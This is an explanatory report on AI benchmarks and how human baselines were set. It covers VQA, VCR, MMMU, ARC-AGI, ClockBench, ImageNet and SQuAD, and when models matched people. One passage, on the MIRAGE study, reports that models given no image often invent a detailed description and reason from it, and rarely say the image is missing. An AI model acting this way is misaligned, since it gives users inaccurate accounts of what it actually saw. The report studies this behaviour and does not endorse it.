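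AI had already passed this baseline when the test came out, so the time to parity was zero. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 57.7%. The best model that answered directly scored only 50.1%, so passing the baseline depended on reasoning first. A later model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct, also passed only when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, which raised its accuracy from 46.7% to 58.3%.

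Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score on the leaderboard, which covers models up to July 2025. It scored 63.3%, almost ten points above the human baseline. However, the experts' 15-minute limit makes the comparison hard to interpret. Nobody can read several hundred thousand words in that time, and in 8% of cases the experts said they did not know the answer.

The results on the easier questions are more informative. *LongBench v2* classes a question as easy only if the human expert answered it correctly within ten minutes. The human score on these questions is therefore 100% by definition, though a second group of experts would probably miss some. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.0%. Its overall lead comes entirely from the remaining questions, many of which the experts might have answered with more time.

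*LongBench v2* can't show how much document length matters, because its long and short documents come with different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the longest group, with 71.0%. Fiction.liveBench avoids this problem. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the test has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for amateur fiction. Its makers shortened each story to several lengths while keeping the details relevant to the question. If a model answers correctly on the short version but wrongly on the full one, the added length is the likely cause.

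The questions require keeping track of what each character knows and of the order of events, and the text often only implies the answer. This is closer to ordinary reading than many earlier long-document tests, which required finding a single planted fact. But with only 36 questions, one answer changes the score at a given length by almost three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

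Novels are harder still. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested whether models could summarise a novel's plot, describe its world and say how much time had passed in the story. None of the seven leading models in the study kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 50,000 English words, which is shorter than most novels. The study appeared in March 2026 and does not cover models released since.

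*LongBench Pro* (2026), a bilingual test, compared 46 models and found that optimising a model for long texts improved its comprehension more than making it larger. Progress on long documents may therefore depend on how much effort developers devote to them, and may not keep pace with progress on short passages.

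## How did visual question answering reach the human baseline?

Visual question answering reached its human baseline in 2021, a year later than the date Stanford HAI gives. That was six years after Agrawal and colleagues released VQA and four years after its second version, VQA v2. Most of the scores below are based on VQA v2.

About 40% of the questions in the first version of VQA call for a yes or no, according to *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017), and most other answers are a single word or a short phrase. AI Index (2021) reports that VQA v2 is larger, with 1.1 million questions. Like the first version, it has ten human answers to each question.

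### How an answer earns its score

Under the scoring rule, a system's answer earns a third of a point for each person who gave the same answer, up to one point. In an example from *Visual Question Answering*, a set of University of Colorado lecture slides, ten people looked at a picture and answered "Which side of the room is the toilet on?" Seven said "right", and the other three said "left", "right side" and "center".

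A system earns the full point for answering "right" and nothing for "bottom". It earns only a third of a point for "right side", although that means the same thing as "right", and also a third for "left", which is almost certainly wrong.

The official calculation has one more step. It leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the rule to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. "Left" earns 1/3 in the nine rounds that include the person who said it and 0 in the other round, so its final score is

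(9 × 1/3 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.3.

By the same arithmetic, an answer that three people gave earns 0.9, and one that at least four people gave earns full credit. This step scores systems the same way as people, because a person's answer can only be compared with the other nine. People lose points when they disagree with one another, which helps explain why the human baseline is only about 81%.

Contradictory answers can both earn full marks. In an example from the slides, ten people judged whether a picture looked scary. Four said yes and six said no, so a system would get full marks for either answer.

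### Answering without the image

Some questions about an image are easy to answer without looking at it. A system that always says bananas are yellow will usually be right, because people mostly photograph ripe ones. Researchers call this shortcut a language prior.

VQA v2 was designed to make this shortcut less useful by pairing similar images for which the same question has different answers. For example, it might pair a photograph of a yellow banana with one of a green banana. A system that ignores the image will give the same answer both times, so it can be fully right only once.

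Models could still answer many VQA v2 questions from the wording alone. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues trained BERT, the language model that did so well on SQuAD, to answer VQA v2 questions without any images. It scored 43.7%, about half the human score of 84.7% on the same questions. A network given only the images scored 24.9%, barely more than the 24.7% for giving the most common answer every time.

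Still, if every question had a partner with a different answer, a system that ignored the images could not score much above 50%. The leading systems scored 70% or more, so they must have been using the images. A stricter variant, VQA-CP, makes the answers that were common in training rare in the test.

### From 55% to 84%

The table shows some of the best scores over time. The human baseline is 80.78% or 80.83%, depending on which part of the test set is used.

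| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 55.4% |
| July 2017 | Up-Down | 70.3% |
| 2019 | MCAN | 75.2% |
| 2020 | MoViE+MCAN | 76.4% |
| 2021 | VinVL | 77.5% |
| 2021 | SimVLM | 80.3% |
| 2021 | AliceMind-MMU | 81.3% |
| 2022 | BEiT-3 | 84.0% |
| 2022 | PaLI | 84.3% |

The first figure comes from AI Index (2022) and the second from OpenCodePapers' *visual question answering on vqa v2 test std*, a list of published results. VQA v2 did not exist in 2015, so the first score must come from either the original questions or a later test of an old design. Either way, the new version did not slow progress for long, since by July 2017 the record on VQA v2 was 15 points above the 2015 figure.

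Early systems joined two existing networks. VGG, the runner-up in the 2014 ImageNet contest, turned the image into a list of numbers, and an LSTM did the same for the question. Up-Down added a network trained to detect objects, so the system could attend to particular objects as well as the whole image.

Progress then slowed, and the winning score rose by only 1.1 points between the 2019 and 2020 contests. In 2021, the record rose by almost five points. By then, developers were pretraining transformers on many images with accompanying text. The 2021 jump does not fit the pattern Stanford HAI described in 2024, in which scores rise quickly at first and more slowly later.

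PaLI, a Google model, scored 3.5 points above the human baseline on VQA in 2022. A year later, Stanford HAI noted no further improvement and dropped both VQA and ImageNet from its report.

### Why the date is 2021 and not 2020

The AI Index editions published at the time contradict the 2020 date. The 2021 edition gave the best result of the 2020 contest as 76.4%, which is more than four points below the human baseline and about 95% of human performance on the scale Stanford HAI used in 2024. The 2022 edition put the best score as of 2021 at 79.8%, which it described as close to the human baseline.

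That edition missed the result that did pass the baseline. In 2021 a team at the Chinese company Alibaba reported an accuracy of 81.26%, against 80.83% for people. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, AliceMind-MMU, as the first on the contest's leaderboard to match people. In the paper's list of earlier leaders, the highest score attributed to a 2020 paper is 78.40%, for a system called UNIMO, so the list does not support parity in that year.

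Stanford HAI gave 2020 as the year visual question answering reached the human baseline, without naming a system or a score. The date may partly reflect a change of source. The 2021 and 2022 editions of the AI Index used figures from the VQA contest, while the 2023 edition used Papers With Code, a website that collected results from research papers. But the 2023 edition prints no score for 2020, so it doesn't explain the date.

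Moving the date by one year makes little difference to the claim that AI matched people on all three tasks at about the same time, but it matters more for how quickly AI did so. If parity came in 2021, AI took six years to match people on the original VQA, about the same as on ImageNet, and four years on VQA v2. It took 13 to 27 months on SQuAD.

### What Alibaba's system combined

AliceMind-MMU passed the human baseline by 0.43 percentage points, and it needed many models to do so. Its main component combined the votes of 46 transformers, which differed mainly in how they represented the image. Some used a list of detected objects, which helps with counting. Others used a grid of features covering the whole image, which preserves the background, or a series of small square patches. Seven used all three.

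Yan and colleagues pretrained these models on more than nine million pairs of images and sentences. As in BERT's pretraining, the models had to predict hidden words, but they could also use the image. In another task, they had to judge whether a sentence matched an image.

The team also modified the transformer's attention mechanism, which computes a relevance score for every pair of inputs. Each pair could be two words, two parts of the image, or one of each. AliceMind-MMU multiplied the scores for pairs of the same kind by one learned number and the scores for mixed pairs by another, so each layer could learn how much weight to give to connections between the words and the image. In one test, this raised a single model's accuracy from 76.75% to 77.17%.

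Even a vote among all 46 models reached an accuracy of only 80.05%, below the human baseline. To find out what was missing, Yan and colleagues collected the questions on which their system had very low confidence and used an algorithm to sort them into five groups. Two groups, which together held about 42% of these questions, were about text in the image, such as the words on a sign or the number on a train. Another 10% asked for the time on a clock.

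The voting models were badly suited to reading text because they chose every answer from a fixed list of 3,129 common ones. They treated VQA as a classification task, as ImageNet systems did, but a shop sign can contain words that are not on the list. The team therefore added a second component that transcribed the writing in an image with text recognition software and then selected a stretch of it as the answer, much as systems did on SQuAD. This raised accuracy to 81.00%, past the human baseline.

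A third component read clocks. Yan and colleagues labelled almost 10,000 clocks in photographs and trained a network to find the dial and predict the hour and minute. A small additional network assigned each question to one of the three components. With the clock reader, accuracy on questions about numbers rose from 69.75% to 72.55%, and overall accuracy reached 81.27% on this part of the test set.

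The last 1.2 points came from finding the benchmark's most frequent difficulties, such as reading signs and clocks, and building a component for each. These are real abilities, and a person who had neither would struggle with many of the questions. Systems made early progress on DROP, the reading test with arithmetic, in a similar way. Such gains are weak evidence of how a system would do on a test with different difficulties.

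### Where people stayed ahead

AliceMind-MMU beat people on only one of the three types of question.

| Question type | People | AliceMind-MMU |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| Number | 81.3% | 72.0% |
| Other | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| All questions | 80.8% | 81.3% |

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of questions. About 13% of the training questions ask for a number. If the test set has the same mix, raising that share to 17% would have been enough to put people ahead again.

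The system's lead also came from the type of question on which people agree least. "Right" and "right side" count as different answers, and a system trained on hundreds of thousands of questions can learn which wording most people prefer.

Yan and colleagues also sorted 1,000 questions by the abilities they require. People outscored the system most on reading text, by 76.6% to 52.0%, despite the system's special component. They also did better on counting, by 81.3% to 77.8%. The system could usually count a few objects but failed when there were many small ones. It outscored people on identifying things that take specialised knowledge, such as dog breeds (68.1% to 59.8%). It also scored higher on reading clocks, but the sample had only seven such questions.

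### Questions written to defeat a model

While the best systems were closing in on the human baseline, people could still easily find questions the systems could not answer. Sheng and colleagues showed this on Kiela and colleagues' Dynabench platform. They had online workers ask MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 contest, questions about a photograph. A worker could stop after getting one wrong answer from the model or after ten attempts. Other workers then checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question could be answered from the image.

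The workers asked 208,932 questions, and 36% of them passed both checks. Finding one took about five attempts and three and a half minutes on average. For one photograph, three models in the study correctly counted two cats but got the brand of the television wrong.

The final test, Human-Adversarial VQA, has 46,807 of these questions. People scored 89.0% on it, and the model that the workers had tried to fool scored 13.9%.

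The 13.9% score exaggerates the model's weakness because the test contains only questions it had already failed. The questioners' 36% success rate is more informative. The same model scored 73.6% on ordinary VQA v2 questions, losing about a quarter of the available points, so questioners who tried to trick it made it fail only moderately more often.

The results for other models are harder to dismiss. Those that used both the image and the question scored between 28% and 37%, although several had scored above 70% on VQA v2. BERT, which was given no images, scored 30.2%. Always giving the same answer to each type of question ("no" for yes-or-no questions, "2" for number questions) scored 31.9%. Most of the models therefore gained no measurable benefit from the images on these questions.

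Some of the failures were specific to one trained copy of a model. When Sheng and colleagues trained a second copy of MoViE+MCAN from a different random starting point, it scored 30.0%, more than twice the score of the copy the workers had questioned. Lack of training on this kind of question also contributed. Two models improved by six to eight points after further training on the new questions, but neither reached 40%.

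The best model overall, M4C, could read text. This agrees with Alibaba's finding that text was a major weakness of systems built for VQA. The test may therefore have been easier for AliceMind-MMU than for the models in the study, none of which had reached the human baseline on VQA v2.

### Tests designed around reasoning

Stanford HAI used VQA to represent "visual reasoning", but most of its questions require little reasoning. In Yan and colleagues' sample, 767 of the 1,000 questions called for everyday knowledge of things like colours, weather and food. Only 159 required the system to relate objects, for instance by comparing their sizes or positions. On those questions AliceMind-MMU scored 71.2% and people scored 70.2%, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

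Other benchmarks from the same years focus on reasoning. CLEVR uses computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, so the objects are easy to recognise and the difficulty lies in multi-step questions, such as how many cubes are to the left of the red sphere. GQA asks similar questions about real photographs. In NLVR2, the system must decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. These tests were not entirely separate from VQA, since Alibaba's team used GQA questions to pretrain AliceMind-MMU.

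Progress was faster on NLVR2 than on VQA v2 in at least one period. The 2023 AI Index reproduces a table of results for Microsoft's BEiT-3 model. The table lists NLVR2 (as "NLVR") under "visual reasoning" and VQA v2 under "visual QA". BEiT-3 raised the record on NLVR2 from 87.0% to 92.6%, which closed 43% of the gap to 100%. It raised the record on VQA v2 from 82.3% to 84.0%, which closed only about 10% of the gap.

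The two percentages are not directly comparable. Guessing gets about half of NLVR2's true-or-false items right, so a score of 92.6% is closer to chance than it looks. On VQA v2, no system can score 100%, because it cannot earn full credit on questions where no four people gave the same answer.

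## Do newer tests of visual reasoning rise in the same way?

Scores on newer tests of visual reasoning have risen at very different speeds. Systems took more than five years to match people on Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a test about scenes from films. They took about two years to pass the middle of three expert baselines on MMMU, a collection of university exam questions with images. In March 2026, the best model on ClockBench read about half of the clocks correctly, while people read nine out of ten.

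ARC-AGI, a series of grid puzzles, also comes up in discussions of visual reasoning, although it is debatable whether it belongs there.

### Giving a reason for the answer

Stanford HAI's 2024 chart plots Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) separately and shows AI still below human performance. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced the test, which has 290,000 questions about stills from films. A system chooses one of four answers and then one of four reasons for it. It gets credit only if both are correct, so random guessing scores about 6%.

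In one still, a person points a gun at another, and the task is to explain why. The correct answer is that two of the people are robbing a bank and the third is its manager. The four possible reasons for this answer all relate to banks or robbery. The correct one is that there seems to be a bank vault in the background, and an accomplice is waiting beside it for someone to open it.

People who write wrong answers for a test tend to leave patterns in them, which a system can learn to spot without understanding the question. VCR's creators avoided this by reusing right answers. Each one also serves as a wrong answer to three other questions, so every answer in the dataset is right a quarter of the time. To decide whether answer j would make a good wrong answer to question i, an algorithm computes

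log(relevance of answer j to question i) + λ × log(1 − similarity of answer j to the right answer).

Language models estimate the relevance and the similarity as probabilities, and λ sets how heavily similarity counts. If λ is 1, a candidate with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 scores −2.5, because its high similarity means it is probably a rewording of the right answer. A candidate with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 scores −0.7, so it is the better choice for a wrong answer.

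The method removed the flaw it was designed to fix. BERT scored 7.3% when it received only the answers and reasons, hardly better than guessing. But it scored 35.0% when it also received the question, still without the image. That is about four-fifths of the score of the best system in the paper, which used the image and reached 44.0%. The best system designed for VQA scored only 17.2%.

The human baseline is 85.0%. Five online workers answered 200 of the test questions, another five chose the reasons, and a majority vote decided each choice. With so few questions, chance could have moved the result by about five points in either direction. The creators also partly determined the baseline by picking a value of λ at which people scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions.

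The test's leaderboard, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, shows how the record rose. An asterisk marks an ensemble.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | R2C | 44.0% |
| September 2019 | UNITER* | 66.8% |
| June 2020 | ERNIE-ViL* | 70.5% |
| November 2022 | HunYuan_vcr | 75.6% |
| September 2023 | GPT4RoI | 81.6% |
| July 2024 | OV-Grounding | 85.0% |

The record rose by 22.8 points in the first ten months, by only 8.8 points in the next three years, and then by 9.4 points in less than two years. Some later entries were a new kind of system, such as ViP-LLaVA, which scored 81.3% in January 2024. It builds on LLaVA, a model that feeds image features into a large language model. But GPT-4, a strong general model, scored only 56.2% in March 2023 when given four worked examples.

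OV-Grounding's score equals the human baseline, so the parity date is 10 July 2024 and the time to parity is five years and seven months. Stanford HAI called 2024 a turning point because VCR had been one of the few benchmarks in its survey on which AI consistently trailed people. The OV-Grounding entry is anonymous, so it is hard to say what produced the final gain. Nobody had posted a higher score by April 2026. Because the human baseline is uncertain, GPT4RoI may already have matched people ten months before OV-Grounding.

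### University exams with images

MMMU, a dataset released in 2023, covers university subjects. Yue, Ni and colleagues report in *MMMU* that about 50 students collected its 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. The images include circuit diagrams, sheet music, body scans and political cartoons.

One question is to find the voltage across a transistor in a circuit diagram with sources of 5 and 10 volts and resistors of 4,000 and 5,000 ohms. The current is 5 / 4,000 amps, or 1.25 milliamps. The voltage drop across the 5,000-ohm resistor is therefore 6.25 volts, which leaves 10 − 6.25 = 3.75 volts across the transistor. A system has to both read the circuit correctly and know the method.

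In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7% and Google's Gemini Ultra scored 59%. The human baseline has three levels of expert performance: low (76.2%), medium (82.6%) and high (88.6%). As with SQuAD, the date when models match humans depends on which level one uses.

- Systems passed the low baseline in 2024, when the record rose by 18.8 points.
- They had passed the medium one by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.5%.
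- They had not quite reached the high one by February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 88.2%, according to Stanford HAI.

The remaining gap of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions on the 900-question validation set, so later models may well have closed it.

Better vision was probably not the main reason for this rise. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes and attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. A model could therefore improve a great deal on MMMU by learning more facts and reasoning better, even if it interpreted images no more accurately. Yue and colleagues also warned that a high score would not show that a system matched skilled adults in general, since university exams are only one kind of task.

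### The same exams without the images

Some MMMU questions can be answered without the image. One asks for the order of the five stages of a viral infection shown in a figure and gives four options. Llama 3, a language model given no image, wrote that it could not see the figure and then picked the correct order using background knowledge of biology.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, tried to remove such questions. They gave each question, without its image, to four language models ten times each, and dropped it if at least three models were right more than half the time. They then drew a sample from the remaining questions and raised the number of options per question from four to as many as ten. They also made a second version of each question, a photo or screenshot that contains both the text and the image.

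OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original test. Its scores on the new one show what each change cost it.

| Version of the test | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Original MMMU | 69.1% |
| Filtered questions, usually four options | 64.7% |
| Filtered questions, usually ten options | 54.0% |
| Ten options, question inside the image | 49.7% |

Filtering the questions lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points, and adding answer options lowered it by another 10.7. Fewer lucky guesses explain about half of the 10.7-point drop. If GPT-4o knew the answer to 53% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would score 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten. The other five points must have another cause, such as new wrong options that were more plausible than the old ones.

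No one took MMMU-Pro to set its human baselines of 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4%. Yue and colleagues estimated them from experts' answers to the original MMMU, assuming that people would do equally well when the question is part of the image. MMMU-Pro is therefore more useful for comparing models than for determining when they match human performance.

The filter also missed many questions that models can answer without the image. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six visual benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The lowest figure for any of the six benchmarks, which included MMMU-Pro, was about 60%. Random guessing gets only about 13% of MMMU-Pro questions right, so it cannot explain most of the accuracy that remained on that benchmark.

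The models rarely pointed out that there was no image. They often described one in detail and reasoned from the description, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. This affects the scores, because GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A filter that relies on the guesses models make when told there is no image, as MMMU-Pro's largely did, may therefore keep questions that a model can answer without the image.

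In an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it had no X-rays to learn from, it must have learned patterns that link the benchmark's questions to their answers.

How much the image matters varies widely with the subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared five models across ten subject areas and found that seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. On 46% of the questions, at least one of the five models was right without the image. That figure overstates what any single model can do without the image, since five models have five chances to guess correctly.

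MMMU scores have therefore risen partly because language models contain more knowledge. The images do help, but it is hard to tell from a record score how much of the improvement came from better visual perception.

### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. For example, the rule might be to mirror every shape on the left half onto the right half. Unlike MMMU, the puzzles require almost no factual knowledge.

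The first version of ARC-AGI appeared in 2019. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on puzzles that the organisers had kept private, according to Stanford HAI. The harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025. The best systems solved about 3% of it that May, but Stanford HAI put the record at 84.6% in February 2026, and by July it was above 90%. Systems took more than five years to reach a high score on the first version and about nine months on the second.

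Scores on these puzzles also depend on the model's reasoning setting and the software used with it. GPT-5.2 solved 43.3% of ARC-AGI-2 at its "high" reasoning setting and 52.9% at the next setting up. With software that refined its answers, it solved 72.9%. A chart of the best score each month therefore combines gains from better models, more computing time and better software. Stanford HAI's chart for ARC-AGI-2 has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether or when models matched people either.

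It is disputed whether the puzzles test visual reasoning at all, because models often receive the grids as text. Each colour becomes a digit, and each row becomes a line of digits. With 0 for an empty square, the mirror rule turns

0 3 0 0 0 0

into

0 3 0 0 3 0.

Where a person sees a shape and its reflection, a language model can get the same result by copying the first three digits in reverse order, without any image. Because the input is text, the model doesn't have to find edges or tell colours apart. Text also makes some things harder, since two squares that touch vertically are six digits apart in this example and further apart in a wider grid.

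The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is weak evidence of how quickly AI is getting better at interpreting images, because a model that has read the grids as text has not shown that it can find the same patterns in a picture. The case for counting ARC-AGI as visual reasoning is that its rules concern shape, symmetry and position, and that people solve the puzzles by looking at them. Stanford HAI instead lists ARC-AGI-2 under general reasoning and describes it as a test of abstraction and pattern inference, which fits the evidence better.

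### Reading a clock

ClockBench, from 2025, tests something most people learn as children. It has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. People read 90.1% of the valid clocks correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, scored 18.9%, and the best model in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 50.6%. (Stanford HAI gives slightly different figures elsewhere in the same chapter, 50.1% for the model and 90.7% for people.)

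The models' mistakes differed from people's in size as well as number. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes. The models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours, as one would expect from a system that confuses the hour and minute hands.

Some models seem to default to one answer when asked to read a clock. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of photographs of real clocks and 51% of computer-generated ones, whatever time they showed. Advertisers usually set watches to ten past ten, so that time will be far more common than any other in training images taken from the internet. Defaulting to "10:10" is the same kind of shortcut as answering "yellow" to every question about bananas.

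Fu, González and colleagues (2025) also suspected the training data, and in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* they tested whether extra training would help GPT-4.1. Stanford HAI reports that training on 5,000 artificial clock images improved performance on familiar designs but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that mixed up the two hands also became worse at judging which way a hand pointed. Stanford HAI concludes that the main problem is combining several visual cues, and that a lack of data matters less.

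The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has seen few clocks at unusual times may never have had to combine the cues. Alibaba's VQA system, which had a separate network for clocks, shows that clock reading was possible years earlier without a general advance in visual reasoning, but general models did not acquire the skill as they improved.

The gap may have narrowed since March 2026. GPT-5.4 more than tripled the 15% that GPT-5.2, a recent predecessor, had scored on ClockBench. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a study of software that draws clocks, used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, alongside a specialised clock reader, to check what time the drawings showed. This suggests that the researchers considered the models useful for reading clocks, but it doesn't show how the models compare with people.

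Models have also struggled with simple visual tasks other than reading clocks. *BabyVision* (2026) introduced 388 questions about visual abilities that, it says, children develop before they can talk. Consistent with the ClockBench results, it found that models could reason well about images and still lack these basic skills.

### Different speeds within one task family

The contrast is clearest in the same models' scores on different tests. These scores come from Stanford HAI's 2026 report, and the models' settings sometimes differed between tests.

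| Model | MMMU | ARC-AGI-2 | ClockBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 77.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 69.2% | 8.9% |

All three models scored above the medium expert baseline on MMMU but misread most clocks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved far more grid puzzles than GPT-5.2 did at this setting but read fewer clocks. If visual reasoning were a single ability that improved at a single speed, a model's position on one of these tests would better predict its position on the others.

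How hard a test is for people is also a poor guide to how soon AI catches up. Even the best experts miss about one MMMU question in nine, while clock reading is routine for most adults. On the tests with fast gains, models can rely largely on language. A model can answer many MMMU questions from knowledge alone and read an ARC-AGI grid as digits, but it has to see a clock's hands to tell the time. This explanation fits the four tests here, but four are too few to establish it.

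The times to parity differ by a factor of about five. Systems needed roughly a year to pass MMMU's low expert baseline, four years to match people on VQA v2, and more than five and a half on VCR. They had not reached parity on ClockBench in the March 2026 figures, but the test was then only about six months old, so parity could still come relatively quickly.

The dates are just as spread out. Systems matched people on VQA in 2021 and on VCR in 2024, but in March 2026 they still scored 40 points below people on ClockBench. These dates span more than four years within visual reasoning alone, nearly as long as the five years between Stanford HAI's first and last dates for image classification, reading comprehension and visual reasoning.

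## Whose performance does the human baseline record?

Every parity date depends on a human score, and the methods for obtaining that score differed greatly across ImageNet, SQuAD and VQA. ImageNet's baseline is the score of one person who had practised for the test. SQuAD's comes from online workers who were advised to spend about 24 seconds on each question. VQA's measures how much ten people agreed with one another.

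### One person who had practised

To measure human accuracy on ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator chose five categories per photograph. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that some of the categories existed. The team therefore relied on two annotators who practised first.

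| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The well-known 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet is that of one person, the first of two annotators. The second annotator's error rate was more than twice as high, and almost half of that annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, did worse than the first annotator but better than the second. Its error rate was a third higher than the first's and less than half the second's.

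Of the 204 images that both annotators labelled, there were five that neither got right. Counting an image as correct if either person got it right would give a human error of about 2.4%, half of GoogLeNet's 4.9% on the same images.

The first annotator's error rate is also imprecise, because it rests on only about 76 mistakes. With a different sample of 1,500 images, the same person could easily have had an error rate between 4.0% and 6.2%. He and colleagues first passed the baseline in February 2015 with an error rate of 4.94%, which is well inside that range. ResNet's 3.57% later that year is below it, so the 2015 parity date holds, at least for this one annotator.

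### Workers compared with other workers

For each SQuAD test question, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers from online workers. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and the others as the correct answers. They paid the workers $9 an hour and recommended a pace of five questions every two minutes, which works out to 6 cents per question.

This method scores people more strictly than systems. If three workers each mark a slightly different stretch of text, the human attempt gets an exact match score of 0. A system gets full credit for matching any of the three answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that the method probably underestimates people.

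The human score also varied with the questions. Measured the same way, people had an F1 of 86.8% on the test set and 90.5% on the development set. The second figure is evidently the one that *NewsQA* attributed to the SQuAD team. The 2021 AI Index later reported that people had answered multiple-choice questions, but SQuAD has none.

For VQA, Agrawal and colleagues compared each person's answer with those of the other nine. On the photographs in the first version, people scored 83.3% overall, with 95.8% on yes-or-no questions, 83.4% on numbers and 72.7% on other questions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the last figure is low because the scoring requires identical wording.

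The question about which side of the room the toilet is on shows how this limits the human score. The seven people who said "right" get full marks and the other three get nothing, so people average 70%. A system that answers "right" scores 100%, so it can beat the human baseline just by predicting the most common answer.

Systems can learn a lot about which answers are common. People who saw only the questions, without the photographs, scored 40.8% in a test by Agrawal and colleagues. A network also given only the questions scored 50.4%, but it had trained on hundreds of thousands of VQA answers, while the people had to guess. Even always answering "yes" scores 71% on yes-or-no questions, although only 59% of the human answers to them are "yes".

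Disagreement can push a baseline much lower than this. *DAQUAR*, an earlier set of questions about images, had a human baseline of 50.2%, and *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) links that figure to how much people agreed on the answers. A system could have reached "human parity" while getting about half the questions wrong.

### Five people retake the ImageNet test

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison between people and models with more people and better labels. Three of them first reviewed all 182,597 labels that 72 models had proposed for 40,683 photographs from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a newer set built by nearly the same procedure. They accepted several labels for one photograph where appropriate, so people and models could give one answer per photograph instead of five guesses.

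Five of the researchers then trained on 3,000 other photographs. They wrote a guide to the differences between similar categories and asked a member of a local kennel club for help with dogs. For the test, each labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 over 28 days, with 100 example pictures of every category at hand. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each photograph, though some photographs took up to 40 minutes.

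The table compares them with the study's best model, trained on a billion Instagram images. The last column covers only the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% |
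| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% |

In the retest, all five people were more accurate, by 3 to 9 percentage points, than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. The best model of 2020 beat two of the five people on ImageNet but none on ImageNetV2. Its accuracy was 5.9 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while no person's accuracy changed by more than one point.

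On inanimate objects, all five people beat the best model on both sets. They did worse on animals, and all five misclassified the same ten photographs, of nine dogs and a monkey. ImageNet has 118 categories of dog, so its human baseline partly measures how well someone knows dog breeds. Without the dogs, the people's accuracy on ImageNet rose by an average of 1.9 points and the best model's by about half a point.

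These five people were not typical either. They knew the dataset well and helped decide which answers were correct. Three of them had seen the test photographs while checking labels, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. That earlier exposure probably doesn't explain the result, because the other two, D and E, had not seen the photographs and still beat the best model on both sets.

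Models have since caught up with the best of the five on this kind of scoring. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that by 2022 the leading models scored above 97% on a set of ImageNet photographs with multiple accepted labels. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes turned out to be correct, while 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Models therefore matched a well-prepared person on ImageNet some time between 2020 and 2022, at least five years after the date usually given for parity. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different sets of photographs.

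### Claims of superhuman language understanding

Declerck and colleagues examined similar claims about language, mainly for SQuAD and SuperGLUE, the collection of tests that replaced GLUE. In 2023 the best systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparisons are too unfair to justify calling the systems "superhuman".

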